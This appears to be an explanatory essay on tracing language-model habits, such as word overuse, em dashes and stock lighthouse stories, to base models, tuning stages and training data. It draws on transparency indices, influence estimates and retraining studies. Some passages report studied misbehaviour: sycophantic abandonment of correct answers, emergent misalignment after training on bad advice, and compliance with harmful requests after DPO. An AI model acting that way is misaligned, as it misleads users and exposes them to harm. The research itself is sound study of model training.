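GPT-4o used the word "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and the tuned Llama 3 70B used it at 24 times the human rate. GPT-4o's rate was therefore 6.75 times Llama's. The two products may differ in their base models, example answers, raters, tasks, rewards and system prompts. If each of these multiplies the rate by some factor, then

base model × example answers × raters × tasks × rewards × system prompt = 6.75

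Many combinations fit. One factor could be 6.75 and the rest 1, or three could be about 1.89 each, or one could be 13.5 while another halves the rate. Collecting more text from both models would measure the 6.75 more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the factors. Adding a third product would supply one more equation and six more unknowns. Statisticians call this a problem of identification: several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. (Real causes need not multiply so neatly, since the cross-tuning experiment showed that two base models can respond differently to the same data.)

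| Possible cause | How it could produce the gap | What would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o's base model already favoured the word | Counts from both base models |
| Example answers | The answers GPT-4o imitated used the word more | A search of the fine-tuning data, and a version of the model saved just after that stage |
| Raters | OpenAI's raters liked answers with the word more than Meta's did | Both companies' ratings of answers with and without the word |
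| Tasks | GPT-4o practised more tasks that call for lyrical prose | Copies of one base model tuned on different mixes of tasks |
| Rewards | OpenAI's reward signals gave the word a higher score | Scores for pairs of answers that differ only in that word |
| System prompt | Standing instructions asked GPT-4o for vivid writing | Both models run with the same system prompt |

Reinhart and colleagues named only raters and tasks as possible causes of the difference in style between Llama and GPT-4o, but their results suggest that the base models could also be a cause. All the Llama models, base and tuned, overused words like "and" to join clauses, while GPT-4o did not, so some of the difference may have existed before tuning.

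Outsiders can usually set the system prompt when they use a model through its developer's programming interface. They can count words in the output of Llama's base model, but not GPT-4o's, which is unreleased. They can also run the experiment on tasks with an open base model, which would show how practice at summarising can change a model's style, but not whether it changed GPT-4o's. The rating experiments on "delve" had the same limitation, because they tested the preferences of some raters but not those of OpenAI's raters.

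### The wrong explanation for text-davinci-002

Researchers have already made this mistake with text-davinci-002, which the early bias tests called davinci-002. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture who writes as janus, described some of the model's odd behaviour. When asked "are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer to the question. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

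RLHF was a reasonable explanation, since it can concentrate probability on a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI had also used the name InstructGPT for both the RLHF models in its paper and the models it sold. For months, janus attributed the habits to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody objected.

Eleven days after the post appeared, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Several credible sources had told janus so. A side note on OpenAI's website also turned out to mention that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI then published an index of its models, which readers quoted in the comments and Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* partly repeats:

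| Model | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | A base model, pretrained on a mix of text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | Built on code-davinci-002, with supervised fine-tuning on answers by people and on models' answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | An improvement on text-davinci-002, trained with RLHF |

The cause remained uncertain even with the index. A commenter had asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models wrote the top-rated answers. Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few or none from base models, but he didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If one of them had gone through RLHF and already favoured 97, text-davinci-002 could have learned the preference by imitating its answers, which would make RLHF the indirect cause.

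Another researcher at Conjecture tested the RLHF explanation on text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) found that this model did not fixate on 97, although it was trained with RLHF. Across four prompts, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post argues that answers from RLHF models therefore probably did not cause the habit. This evidence is weak because text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, and the older models that wrote the top-rated answers could have behaved differently.

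A commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was much less varied than text-davinci-002 when it wrote poems. The post had measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, which can miss a fixed habit. The commenter cited an OpenAI model that had been trained too hard to sound positive and ended every story with a wedding party. Each word in such a story might be hard to predict even though the ending is always the same.

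OpenAI's index also weakens part of the early evidence on cognitive bias. Itzhak and colleagues compared both tuned davinci models with the original DaVinci as their base, but their actual base was code-davinci-002. The steep rise in the certainty score across these models therefore combines the effects of tuning and different pretraining, a possibility the paper allows for.

The paper also compares davinci-002 with davinci-003 and concludes that RLHF can amplify bias. But raters had already chosen some of the answers that davinci-002 learned to imitate, so human judgments shaped both models. The comparison therefore covers two ways of using ratings and can't isolate the effect of using ratings at all. This problem doesn't affect the results for T5 and Mistral.

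### Base models that are missing or no longer clean

OpenAI began withdrawing code-davinci-002 soon after researchers learned that it was the base model for text-davinci-002. Commenters noted the withdrawal shortly after the 2023 post appeared, adding that OpenAI apparently wouldn't offer GPT-4's base model either. Itzhak and colleagues warn that such withdrawals could prevent others from fully reproducing their results.

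If researchers substitute another company's base model, they cannot separate the effects of tuning from differences in pretraining. Even a model's own base version may be a poor control, because its pretraining data may include some of the large amount of chatbot text posted online since late 2022. Milička and colleagues write that nobody can rule this out for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

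Comparing a model before and after tuning can understate how much of a habit comes from tuning in general, because the base model may have already learned the habit from chatbot text. Suppose that people use a certain word once per million words, and so does a base model trained only on human writing. A second base model, also trained on a lot of chatbot text, uses it three times per million, and twelve times after tuning. A researcher who compares the second model before and after tuning will find a fourfold increase and attribute the earlier threefold increase to pretraining. But the earlier increase may have started in the tuning of another company's assistant, whose answers ended up on the web. The comparison still correctly measures what the second developer's tuning added.

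Milička and colleagues therefore value OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model with a confusingly similar name, as a relatively clean example. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of the contamination in later steel. But the newer assistants in their study started from other base models, so a difference between davinci-002 and GPT-4o could come from several years of changes to pretraining.

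Chatbot text in a base model's pretraining data may not affect its style much. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B still came closest to human English in one study, so any chatbot text in its pretraining data had not given it an obviously assistant-like style on the dimensions measured. Such text may affect other behaviour more, and could be why misleading cues affected Qwen2.5 more before tuning than after. Testing this would require two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining data includes chatbot text.

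### Em dashes and Markdown

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* proposes that the habit comes from Markdown, a way of formatting plain text that uses hyphens to mark list items and rows of hyphens to divide sections. Markdown is common on GitHub, Stack Overflow and other sites that supply pretraining data. The paper argues that models learn from it to use dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens this tendency. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and bullet points disappear, but the em dashes remain because they are also ordinary punctuation.

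The main experiment asked twelve tuned models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. These are some of the rates per 1,000 words:

| Model | Em dashes, no restriction | Em dashes, no Markdown allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
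| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. But in a second run, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words when the prompt forbade them.

The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit the idea that dashes survive an instruction to avoid Markdown because they are ordinary punctuation. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit this pattern, because it used almost as many dashes as GPT-4.1 at first but nearly stopped when given that instruction. The paper attributes the difference to tuning, but Claude may also have read the instruction more broadly, as a request for plainer writing. In that case, the experiment measures how models interpret instructions as much as where their dashes come from.

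The paper compares a base model with its tuned version only once, in the small Llama 3.1 8B test described earlier. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. If the two models were equally likely to use a dash, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Meta's tuned models also used none in roughly 40,000 words of the main experiment, so the drop is probably real.

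It is much less clear that the base model had a tendency that needs explaining. It used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, about a seventh of the human average. The paper treats the four dashes as evidence that pretraining on Markdown gave the model a leaning toward them, but a model that had learned punctuation from books and newspapers would also use some.

At least three other explanations fit the same figures. The paper cites the software engineer Sean Goedecke's suggestion that the dashes come from digitised nineteenth-century books, written when dashes were most popular. Raters may also have preferred dashes because dashes make prose sound educated. And a developer can change how often its model uses them, as Sam Altman of OpenAI has acknowledged doing for ChatGPT in response to users' preferences. The paper accepts that the first two explanations could operate alongside its own.

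Each explanation predicts something different. If Markdown is responsible, a base model pretrained on very little of it should use fewer dashes. If old books are responsible, removing them from the pretraining data should reduce dashes. If raters are responsible, they should choose the version with dashes when two answers are otherwise the same. As things stand, the Markdown theory can explain any rate of dashes in a tuned model, because tuning could have strengthened or suppressed the tendency. The paper concedes that this makes the theory hard to test.

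The most useful next step would be to compare base and tuned versions in a family where the tuned model uses many dashes. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released base versions of GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek appears to have released a base version of V3, which would make the test possible.

### What developers publish

Developers publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about the data that shaped their behaviour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquired its training data, including who wrote new material, what instructions the writers received, and which models generated synthetic data. Four others cover the company's policy on model behaviour.

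| Company | Data acquisition | Model behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 67% |

OpenAI's 8% is a single point unrelated to tuning. The company earned it for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives the company's score on each question for its o3 model, has "Not disclosed" for the sources of new human data, the instructions and pay of the people who produced it, and the sources and purpose of synthetic data. It quotes the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document OpenAI published with those models in 2025, which lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data. A reader can't tell from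 this whether people wrote answers, rated them or did both. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI published the number of InstructGPT's contractors, the size of each dataset and how often the raters agreed.

The index requires very little disclosure. One of its sample answers on synthetic data would fit in a single sentence: one model wrote the instruction-tuning data, and another wrote the candidate answers that people chose between. A similar sentence about text-davinci-002 would have prevented months of confusion.

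The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, and fewer companies submitted their own reports. The questions about training methods stayed largely the same, so they show the trend better. About half of the companies now disclose the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 came late.

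New laws may lead developers to disclose more. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, a California law has required developers since January 2026 to post summaries of their training datasets, including the sources and types of data. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

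A summary of datasets would help outsiders assess only some of the rival explanations for a model's habit. It might show that the developer had bought ratings or used another model's answers, but not which answers the raters chose, how the reward model scored them, or how the model wrote before and after each stage of tuning.

### Reasons for secrecy

Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of disclosure, though these are mostly their own analysis and not statements by developers. Companies that describe their training data may give evidence to people suing them for copyright infringement, and Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Companies may also want to keep rivals from learning how they build their models, and some cite security. Companies that declined to take part in the index gave more mundane reasons, including that the team was too busy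 and that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses.

Wan and colleagues reply that every company faces the same pressures, yet the scores for data acquisition range from 0% to 100%. They conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's perfect score shows that a company can answer the questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may want to know where a model's data came from, and a company with a more advanced model may have more to lose by describing its methods.

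The copyright argument is also weaker for tuning than for pretraining. It mainly concerns books, articles and web pages by people who never agreed to their use. Ratings and example answers from a developer's paid contractors shouldn't raise the same problem, although answers copied from a competitor's model might raise others.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold some of the raw data, because the data can include users' conversations. But a developer can publish counts and comparisons without the conversations themselves. OpenAI did this in the goblin case when it reported how often one reward signal had favoured answers with creature words.

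Secrecy hinders research even when it is justified. In the comments on the 2023 post about text-davinci-003, one person thought it plausible that the world was better off with OpenAI's training details unpublished, but was frustrated by how much effort had gone into guessing them. Another replied that everything should have been open from the beginning.

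## Tracing habits in models with open training records

A few developers publish enough for outsiders to investigate a habit the way OpenAI investigated the goblins. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its Tülu and OLMo models. With the tuning data and a version of the model from every stage, researchers can begin to separate causes they couldn't tell apart using only the finished model. They can test each version, search the data, train new models on altered data, or estimate how much each training example contributed to a habit. These methods sometimes give different results. In one case, researchers searched the data and found nothing suspicious, but the data later proved to be the cause of the habit.

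### Testing the model after every stage

Stage-by-stage testing requires a saved copy of the model from each training stage and a test that works on every copy, including the base model. It shows in which stage a habit appeared, but not which examples or rewards in that stage produced it.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* used this method to investigate whether models that learn to write predictable stories also come to prefer them when judging other models' writing. If so, using them as judges would reinforce the loss of variety. The researchers tested four versions of OLMo 2 7B (base, SFT, DPO and final) and three of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, including a prompt about the last phone call ever made.

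To measure predictability, the researchers had the other family's base model read each story, and averaged its surprise over all the tokens:

surprise = −ln(probability that the reader gave to the token that came next)

For stories from Zephyr's base model, the reader's uncertainty about each token averaged 2.105 nats, about the same as choosing among 8.2 equally likely tokens. After SFT, the equivalent number of tokens fell to 4.9. For OLMo 2's stories it fell less, from 6.8 to 5.7. DPO did not lower either figure further.

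DPO also mattered by another measure. The researchers compared how predictable OLMo 2's stories were to its final version and to its base version. The shift from SFT to DPO (0.45) was nearly as large as the shift from base to SFT (0.56). SFT may have made the stories more predictable to any model, while DPO may have given them a style specific to the model family.

As judges, the models barely changed in their preference for predictable stories. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each story's label so that base models could be included. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable one rose by even one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so the true increase could be larger, up to about five points for the pairs that differed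 most.

Training made both judges more sensitive to story length and display order. When asked which story was "more creative", both families leaned further towards longer stories after training. The average gap between a judge's verdicts in the two display orders rose from 15 to 37 percentage points in OLMo 2 and from 15 to 21 in Zephyr. But the trained judges handled this question badly. When shown a story next to the same words in scrambled order, both base models usually chose the intact story, while Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled one 87% of the time. Every version passed this check when asked which story was "better". With that wording, training still moved Zephyr further towards long stories, but it moved OLMo 2 further towards short ones.

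The same method can show when a cognitive bias arises in training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, following each answer with a user objection such as "Are you sure?" The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate roughly unchanged.

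In Tülu 3 8B, which went through the same three kinds of training, the rate of sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage, so DPO does not always make models more sycophantic. The two models' preference data differed, so the data was the next possible cause to check.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is available, researchers can search it for traces of a habit, though some habits leave no obvious traces in text. A search shows how often the traces occur and in which data sets, but their frequency is a poor guide to how much they affect the model.

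Sycophancy in Olmo 3 is a habit of the second kind. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs (0.004%) in its preference data in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. The chosen answers were also no more agreeable in general than the rejected ones. A judge model found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance.

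Names and places are much easier to search for. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of them, a keeper in 48% and someone called Elias in 27%.

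They then looked for these words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives rates per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

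The tuning data partly explain the names, which are far more common there than in novels. They explain much less about the lighthouse, which the models mentioned about 300 times as often as the stories in the tuning data did. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data contained any of the 11 words.

That share, just under 4%, may understate what the model learned about open requests. Many of the stories are fan fiction about existing characters, so they wouldn't include Elias. Hamilton and Mimno don't give the more relevant figure, the share among stories whose requests left the characters and setting open, but they found that lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction and did not dominate it.

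The words were more common in the data for later stages, appearing in 3% of the SFT stories, 8% of the DPO stories and 11% of the reinforcement learning stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers for DPO. DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, so the 8% is hard to interpret without the rate in the rejected answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would give the model no obvious reason to prefer them.

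Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn during tuning to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in Olmo 3's tuning stories, and then fall back on the safest stories they have seen. This could explain why the cartoon characters disappear, but not why a lighthouse replaces them, since a harmless story can be set anywhere. A slight preference for lighthouses among the safe stories might explain that, if preference training amplified it.

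They tested only finished models, so they can't say when the habit began. The obvious next step is to have the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 write stories from the same prompts. If their explanation is right, lighthouses should become common at the stage where cartoon characters and adult content disappear. Tuning can't be the original source if the base model already writes about lighthouses when asked for a story. The experiment should be cheap, since generating the original 20,000 stories cost $180.

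### Training on data of known composition

To find out what a model would have learned from different data, researchers have to change the data and train again, as in the cross-tuning experiment, because counting can't show this. If the training sets differ in one known respect, any differences between the resulting models must come from that difference or from chance. The method is expensive, it tests only causes that someone has thought of, and the training sets are often simpler than real ones.

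Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained base versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo on them, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. Their main measure was

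agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

For example, if 70% of the training answers came from group 1 and the trained model's agreement was 0.85, training would have amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered in different wording. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of only their most probable answers. Always giving the most probable answer could still be part of the reason, since a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would then give the majority answer every time. Amplification was weakest when reinforcement learning came last, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training data did not cover, the models' opinions shifted in the same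 direction, but less.

A model's earlier training also affected what it learned from later data. Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99 and trained them further. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all of them close to even. DPO on balanced data left them near where they had started, and correcting a strong leaning required data in which a clear majority of answers came from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning never restored the balance, whatever the data. Someone who searched only the last stage's data could therefore find it balanced even though the model leaned strongly.

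Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on some of the Llama models' answers to ordinary tasks. The smaller models picked up the Llama models' preferences, even though the tasks included no opinion questions. Many open models learn from the answers of commercial ones, so they could inherit leanings that no search of their training data would reveal.

Blank and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in a realistic training set, which explained Olmo 3's sycophancy. Qwen3 32B had written the chosen answers in about half of the preference data, and Qwen3 0.6B had written the rejected ones. When a user objected, the 32B model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. Blank and colleagues argue that DPO moved the student towards the larger model's behaviour in general, including behaviour that none of the examples showed.

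To test this, they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. The student's rate of giving in was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the reversed ones. They also trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers and compared each student's rate with

ln(chosen teacher's rate ÷ rejected teacher's rate)

This quantity accounted for 76% of the variation between students. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase. Tülu 3's rate more than doubled after training on preference data from the same two Qwen models, although its original DPO stage had slightly reduced the rate.

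It is not entirely clear what the student learned, because the ratio may partly reflect a difference in the teachers' size or ability. Each pair of teachers came from a single family, and larger models tended to be more sycophantic. An experiment with pairs of equally capable teachers that differed only in sycophancy would settle this.

### Scoring individual examples

Retraining for each of 260,000 examples is out of the question, so researchers estimate each one's effect instead. An influence estimate takes the trained model, a measure of the behaviour and a training example, and returns a single number:

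influence of example *m* = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures the behaviour, such as how often the model mentions lighthouses, and ℓₘ is the model's error on example *m*. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's weights increases. H describes how steeply the total training error curves around the current weights. Where it curves steeply, moving the weights quickly raises the error on the rest of the data, so a single example can change them only slightly.

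Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it increases lighthouses at a rate of 3 and reduces the error on one example at a rate of 2. The gradients are then 3 and −2. If H is 10, the influence is −3 × (1/10) × (−2) = 0.6. Because this is positive, giving the example more emphasis in training would produce more lighthouses. If H were 100, the influence would be 0.06.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, and a real model has billions of weights. Researchers therefore approximate H, or leave it out and measure how closely the two gradients point the same way. These shortcuts can fail, so researchers need to check the estimates by removing the highest-scoring examples, training the model again, and seeing whether the behaviour declines more than it does after removing the same number of examples at random.

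In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers in others, to training examples. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general test questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result came from 12 training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be with a single run.

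The scores were evidently informative, but removing the worst fifth of the examples left most of the problem. The effects of the examples differed a lot in strength. Training on one selected 5% made as many as 60% of answers harmful, while training on a different 5% made only 20% harmful. But the examples were also highly redundant, since even a random 5% produced about the full effect.

Removing training data works better when a behaviour depends on a limited set of examples. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, traced a tendency to comply with certain harmful requests to OLMo 2's DPO stage. The researchers used the model's internal activity, rather than gradients, to rank training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers resembled the change in the model's own answers after DPO. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000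 pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer openly complied with a request that the rejected answer refused.

This method cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for a gradient-based one. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that the cheaper method can work because its comparisons approximate the influence of training data on a concept rather than on a particular answer.

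Blank and colleagues tried Goodfire's method on Olmo 3's sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce it. In separate runs, training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect. The swapped labels had shown that the data caused the sycophancy, but no small subset of the data was responsible.

Stylistic habits may be just as hard to remove. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied several habits Olmo 3 shows after SFT, including using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this did no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns along with the word "valid",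 yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say this to users less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusals.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these habits were already in the model before SFT, as parts of an assistant character that almost any tuning brings out. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of them, which fits the earlier finding that 200 ordinary examples can make a base model follow misleading cues. Olmo 3's base training also included instruction data, so searching only the SFT data would miss an important source.

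To save computing time, they trained a small set of added weights on 1% of the data. The resulting model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. This weakens their evidence, because a habit is hard to measure in a model that often fails to answer. One of their methods did work on a simpler problem, where half of the training examples gave risky financial advice. A judge model found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the harmful answers. The influence estimates did little better than chance even on this problem.

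*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better results for ratings. The researchers reversed some preference labels to imitate raters who favour long or sycophantic answers, and they identified the altered labels better with influence estimates than with any other method they tried. But planted errors are fairly easy to find, since the rest of the data contradict them. An influence estimate describes the effect of changing one example while all the others stay the same, so when thousands of examples teach the same habit, each may score low even though together they cause it.

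### Describing preferences as readable features

Developers use feature analysis to try to describe the data in words and see which differences get higher ratings, because a score doesn't show what a model learns from an example.

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features, such as jargon and flattery, in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived theirs from the data. For each pair of answers, they turned both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model read the pairs where each feature was strongest and named the feature. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

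In ratings from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. Preferences differed between data sets, with jokes helping on LMArena and Reddit but hurting in two collections of ratings made for research. A model trained on a mix of such data could end up with a habit that suits neither group of raters.

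Averages can also hide disagreement among raters of the same data. In one data set, raters strongly preferred bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. A model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to write lists for everyone.

These are correlations, so raters may prefer answers with a certain feature because of something else that accompanies it. In the same data set, answers that mentioned sustainability did badly, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the questions. To test one feature directly, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which raters had strongly favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer in 46% of tests, up from 9%, without getting worse at other tasks.

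The features captured about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict about raters' choices. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accuracy for 50 automatically generated yes-or-no features and 14 written by experts. Either method might have missed the sycophancy in Olmo 3, because the chosen and rejected answers did not visibly differ in how much they agreed with the user.

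*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the training instead of the data. Anand and colleagues had removed a single unlabelled direction from a model's activity, while this study left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that could only turn labelled features up or down. The add-on was trained for two tuned Gemma 2 models with a method similar to DPO. It mostly turned up features related to style and formatting, and reduced the share of active features related to ethics, safety and honesty.

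They then switched off each group of features in the smaller model's add-on and measured its error on the training goal. Removing the ethics, safety and honesty features raised the error from 2.58 to 2.63, while removing the style features raised it to 5.12. Em dashes were among the ten features the add-on strengthened most in this model, which slightly supports the idea that preference data reward them.

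But the add-on also badly damaged the models. The larger one's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 35% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fit preference data largely through style, but ordinary preference training, which leaves a model coherent, may work differently. The add-on could also act at only one layer, and the language model that sorted the features into groups agreed only moderately with people.

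### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of the models in these experiments have seven or eight billion parameters, and many details of the results differ even between models of that size. All the models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on the same bad advice, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. Scores from one model worked less well for choosing which examples to remove from another's training data. Ferrao and colleagues found that disabling an average style feature did 37 times as much damage as disabling an average ethics, safety or honesty feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, but only about six times as much in the 9-billion one. A list of influential examples from Olmo 3 therefore can't be assumed to apply to GPT-6 or Claude.

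Shared habits are better evidence that open models can stand in for commercial ones. An OLMo model wrote much the same lighthouse stories as models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so whatever produces them isn't specific to one company's method. But the same habit can have different origins. Olmo 3 was trained partly on answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have copied the habit from them. In that case, finding the source of the habit in Olmo 3 wouldn't explain how OpenAI's models acquired it.

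Findings about how a training method works should carry over better, provided the developer uses that method. If DPO passes on differences between two teachers in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, it probably does so in larger models too, though Blank and colleagues did not test any. This finding would have little bearing on a company that collects ratings from people and has its own model write both answers. Outsiders usually don't know which approach a company uses.

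AI companies can apply the same methods to their own training records. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic found that certain data sets had led Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real. OpenAI used a simple version of this approach when it searched its fine-tuning data for mentions of goblins. To test such findings convincingly, a company has to remove the data and train the model again, which costs far more for a large commercial model than for a 7-billion-parameter one.
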